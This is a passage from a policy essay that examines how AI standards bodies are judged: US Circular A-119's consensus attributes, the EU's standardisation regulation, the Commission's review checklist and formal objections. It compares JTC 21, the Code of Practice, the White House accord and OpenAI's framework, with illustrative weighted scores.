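US federal agencies follow OMB's *Circular A-119* (2016), a policy from the president's budget office. It requires them to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. A standard qualifies only if the body's process has five attributes:

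- **Openness:** interested parties have meaningful opportunities to take part, under transparent procedures.
- **Balance:** a broad range of parties takes part, and no single interest dominates.
- **Due process:** participants get adequate notice, time to study drafts, access to each other's objections and an impartial way of resolving conflicts.
- **Appeals:** somebody impartial hears complaints about procedure.
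- **Consensus:** there is general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of comments.

A body that lacks one of these loses the automatic preference, but an agency may still use its standard if no suitable consensus standard exists. Agencies also consider how much protection a standard gives the public, whether small firms can comply with it, and whether fees kept anyone out of the process.

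The circular makes a sensible distinction that most of the other tests lack. Mainly empirical standards for measurement and testing ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that "embody factors that are less objective". An agency could therefore accept a committee's method for counting wrongful rejections fairly readily, but look much harder at who chose the 5% figure.

The same five attributes matter in antitrust law. When competitors agree on rules for their industry, an American court may treat some agreements as illegal without weighing their benefits. A 2004 law exempts standards organisations from this treatment while they develop standards, but it defines those organisations by the five attributes. Contreras (2019) describes a lawsuit that NSS, a testing company, brought against AMTSO, a group that sets standards for testing antivirus software. In June 2019 the Justice Department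 urged the court not to dismiss part of the case, because it was an open question whether AMTSO qualified as a standards organisation. The six signatories of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, but they would have difficulty claiming this protection if they settled the criteria among themselves.

Circular A-119 sets no numerical limit for balance. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2021) has historically used two: no interest category may exceed one-third of the group deciding on a safety standard, or hold a majority for other standards. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample of JTC 21, companies made up 38% even without the consultants, which would exceed the one-third limit. The comparison is imperfect because national bodies, not individual experts, vote on JTC 21's standards. ANSI's categories also vary with the subject, so developers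 that sell CV-sorting software and employers that buy it might count as separate categories, each with less than a third.

Any limit of this kind also requires a reliable count of the members. Hennessy and Mügge put JTC 21 at more than 1,000 experts, while the Commission's account gives about 200. The larger figure may include people who follow the work through national committees, and counting them would change the balance considerably.

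### Participation duties in EU law

Regulation 1025/2012, which governs European standardisation, requires the standards organisations to publish their work programmes, reply to comments from certain official bodies, and encourage small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups to take part. De Cooman points out that the regulation does not give these groups a vote, so they have one only if an organisation's own rules grant it.

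Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of national standards bodies may take decisions on standards that the European Commission has requested. The Commission had complained that some multinationals held too many votes, especially in ETSI, a European standards organisation that works mainly on telecommunications. The amendment dealt with that problem, but it bars trade unions as well as companies from voting on these standards.

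The regulation gives the four Annex III organisations a right to join European committees and working groups, but they have no such right internationally. Hennessy and Mügge recount that some ISO and IEC committees have rejected requests from the organisations that represent small firms, workers and environmental interests. A European trade union body can therefore be entitled to join JTC 21 but be refused a place on the international committee that wrote the text JTC 21 is adapting.

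The penalty for performing these duties badly is unclear. Each organisation sends the Commission an annual report, and CEN (2026) gathered much of the data for its latest report through an online survey of its own members. The EU could cut its funding for CEN and CENELEC or, in principle, withdraw its recognition of them, but it would then need somebody else to write its standards, so neither step is a credible response to one unbalanced committee.

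The Commission's October 2026 proposal would replace the regulation. According to Adach, it includes new transparency and inclusivity requirements, and The Brussels Times reports that the Commission also wants to cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three small-business organisations welcomed the proposal's objectives on 3 December but called for stronger representation of small firms. ANEC supports timely standards but warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness. Speed and inclusiveness do conflict, because the comment periods in which outsiders can be heard are among the easiest stages to shorten.

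### How the Commission reviews a finished standard

Failing the Commission's own review carries the clearest penalty. The standard is not cited in the Official Journal, so complying with it gives no presumption of conformity.

Reviewers use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC for the outside consultants who usually do this work. According to the European Commission, its criteria include the following:

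- The requirements are coherent with EU legislation.
- The text neither interprets legal requirements nor repeats them unsuitably.
- The wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- The tests are reproducible and can show compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- The requirements concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company.

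The last criterion fits the AI Act badly, because the Act also regulates how companies organise their work. The Commission cited EN 18286, a standard on this subject, so its reviewers presumably did not apply the criterion literally.

When officials tried the checklist on all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025, they found fault with the standards' structure, scope and level of detail, and with how they fitted together. The Commission's summary gives no more detail, so outsiders cannot tell which drafts were too vague and which too detailed. The exercise was still worth doing, because when the Commission relied on outside consultants, it often discovered problems only after a committee had finished, and had to reject the standard or send it back.

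These criteria mainly test content. Suppose the reviewers receive three versions of the clause on wrongful rejections. A version that requires "an appropriate limit" should fail, because it leaves the choice to the developer. Versions that set the limit at 5% and at 8% could both pass if each came with a reproducible test, unless the reviewers decided that setting any number meant interpreting the law. The criteria would not help them choose between the two figures. The result would be the same even if the 8% came from seven experts with the same manager, or if the committee had ignored every comment from a trade union.

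So a standard can pass after a poor process. The Commission monitors the process separately, through its observers and the reports it receives, and the European Ombudsman found no maladministration in that oversight. But the observers cannot look up who employs the experts, so they could easily miss that one company had too much influence on a committee.

Testing content is appropriate for many questions, since a bad measure of accuracy harms job applicants whoever wrote it, but it is inadequate for the choice between 5% and 8%. To judge whether the committee was entitled to make that choice, reviewers would have to examine how it made it.

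### Formal objections

The Commission can later restrict or withdraw a standard's citation if a member state or the European Parliament formally objects, under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, that the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it covers.

Suppose the Commission has cited a standard with an 8% limit, and Spain objects that this is too lax to meet the AI Act's accuracy requirement. The Commission could restrict the citation so that it no longer covered the clause on accuracy. Developers could still use the standard, but they would have to show by other means that their software was accurate enough.

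The right to object is a real check, but it has three limits. First, a trade union or a small developer cannot object itself and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so. Second, the objection must concern the standard's content. Spain would have to show that the text fell short of the law, and showing that the committee had left out older applicants' organisations would not be enough. Third, the Commission decides whether the objection succeeds, although it also approved the standard.

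De Cooman considers the constitutional basis of the system shaky for a related reason. In a case about the EU's financial markets regulator, the EU's top court accepted that a body may hold discretionary powers if courts can review how it uses them. Harmonised standards leave discretion to private bodies, and nobody can ask that court to annul a standard. Formal objections partly make up for this, but the Commission decides them, which is a weak substitute for a court judgment.

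### Four processes compared

Each official test suits a particular kind of body, and none covers a presidential accord or a company's own policy. Six questions apply to all of these. In the table, the company framework is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and "unknown" means that no public account answers the question.

| | JTC 21 | Code of Practice | White House accord | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
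| Who could join? | Experts from national bodies; Annex III organisations by right | More than 1,000 stakeholders commented; 13 appointed experts led the drafting | Six companies signed; their leaders reportedly drafted the principles | Company staff; outsiders may advise |
| What was published? | Usually one draft; no minutes or affiliations | Three drafts and the final text | The final two pages; whether outsiders saw a draft is unknown | Each version; state law now requires reasons for material changes |
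| Did objections get reasons? | The committee must deal with enquiry comments, but may postpone some; its answers are not public | The chairs discussed comments in meetings; whether every objector got an answer is unknown | Unknown | Unknown; state law requires reasons for changes, not replies to critics |
| Who could block the text? | National bodies by vote; the Commission by refusing citation | The Commission and national representatives, by finding it inadequate | Each company, but only for itself | The company's leadership |
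| Who can appeal? | National bodies; after citation, governments and the Parliament can object | No procedure known | No procedure known | No procedure known for outsiders |
| How does revision happen? | Review at least every five years; the committee can start sooner | No fixed date known; a harmonised standard would supersede it | Unknown, though the six agreed to meet regularly | Leadership can change it at any time; state law requires a yearly review |

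JTC 21 has the most complete set of procedures, and the Code's drafting was the easiest for outsiders to follow. The accord has the most unanswered questions. Some of these gaps may be harmless, since a two-page text needs less procedure than a standard with legal effect, but the companies and the White House could quickly clear up most of them.

### How the ranking depends on the weights

The next table gives each process an illustrative mark from 1 to 5 for participation, speed and accountability, followed by four totals. In each of the last three columns, one quality counts for 60% of the total and the other two for 20% each.

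| | Participation | Speed | Accountability | Equal weights | Participation 60% | Speed 60% | Accountability 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.0 | **3.2** |
| Code of Practice | 4 | 3 | 2 | **3.0** | **3.4** | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| White House accord | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's framework | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.0 | **3.6** | 2.4 |

The Code ranks first if participation matters most, OpenAI's framework if speed does, and JTC 21 if accountability does. JTC 21 ranks last if speed matters most, so its rank depends on how the criteria are weighted as well as on how the committee works.

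The marks are as debatable as the weights. The Code gets a 4 for participation because so many people could comment. If participation meant the power to block a text, JTC 21 could reasonably get the 4 and the Code the 3, and JTC 21 would then lead the participation column by 3.4 to 2.8. A reader impressed by the Commission's power to reject the Code might raise the Code's accountability mark from 2 to 3, which would produce a tie at 3.2 in the last column.

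More government control can make a process more accountable but weaken its claim to consensus. Drawing on documents and off-the-record interviews with ten people, Hennessy and Mügge conclude that the EU has robust ways to steer standards bodies, but that using them may endanger the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. If the Commission dictated the 5% limit to JTC 21, a public authority would be answerable for it, but the committee could no longer claim that its members had agreed to it.

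More seriously, a single total lets a strength in one area offset an unrelated weakness. OpenAI can revise its framework quickly partly because nobody outside the company has to agree. This lowers the framework's score for participation but raises its score for speed, so with enough weight on speed, leaving people out improves the total. A total also hides what each text does. OpenAI's framework binds only OpenAI, whereas a harmonised standard shifts the burden of proof for every provider that follows it, so JTC 21 ought to meet a higher bar.

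Minimum requirements avoid most of these problems. The American test already works this way, since a committee that one company dominates fails even if its appeals procedure is excellent. The minimums can vary with the decision. For a limit on wrongful rejections, a government might require at least a 3 for participation, which would rule out the accord and the company framework however fast they were. For a provisional log format, it could accept a 1 for participation and give priority to speed.

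### Passing a test without sharing power

Every test described here is easier to apply to documents than to influence. An assessor can check that a committee published its rules, invited a trade union and answered the union's comments, but it is much harder to check whether the union ever had a chance of changing the standard. ANSI's reviewers, for example, may ask a standards developer for evidence of outreach to interest groups that are not represented. The request is reasonable, but a committee could meet it by inviting organisations that it knew could not afford to come.

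Scholars have proposed tests that go further. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* assesses standards bodies on their freedom from undue influence by vested interests, the soundness and breadth of their reasoning, and their balance between expert authority and democratic accountability. The paper finds serious shortcomings in the EU's approach. These criteria are closer to what matters, but applying them requires judgement, so a committee could dispute an unfavourable verdict more easily than a finding that it lacks an appeals procedure.

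A committee can accept most of the comments it receives without giving anything up, so counting accepted comments can be misleading, even though it looks more objective. Suppose a trade union submits 20 comments on the CV-sorting draft. It uses 18 to correct spelling and terminology, one to request more older applicants in the reference set, and one to request a 5% limit instead of 8%. The committee accepts the 18 corrections and rejects both requests. It can then report that it accepted 90% of the union's comments, although it rejected the only two changes the union cared about.

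An assessor could prevent this by asking each group, before the committee replies, to name the two or three comments that matter most to it. The assessor would then follow only those comments, from the first objection to the published text, and read the committee's stated reasons. A committee might still have good grounds for rejecting all of them. But if consumer groups and trade unions lost on their main points in one standard after another, while developers usually won on theirs, the committee would need to explain why, even if it had followed every rule.
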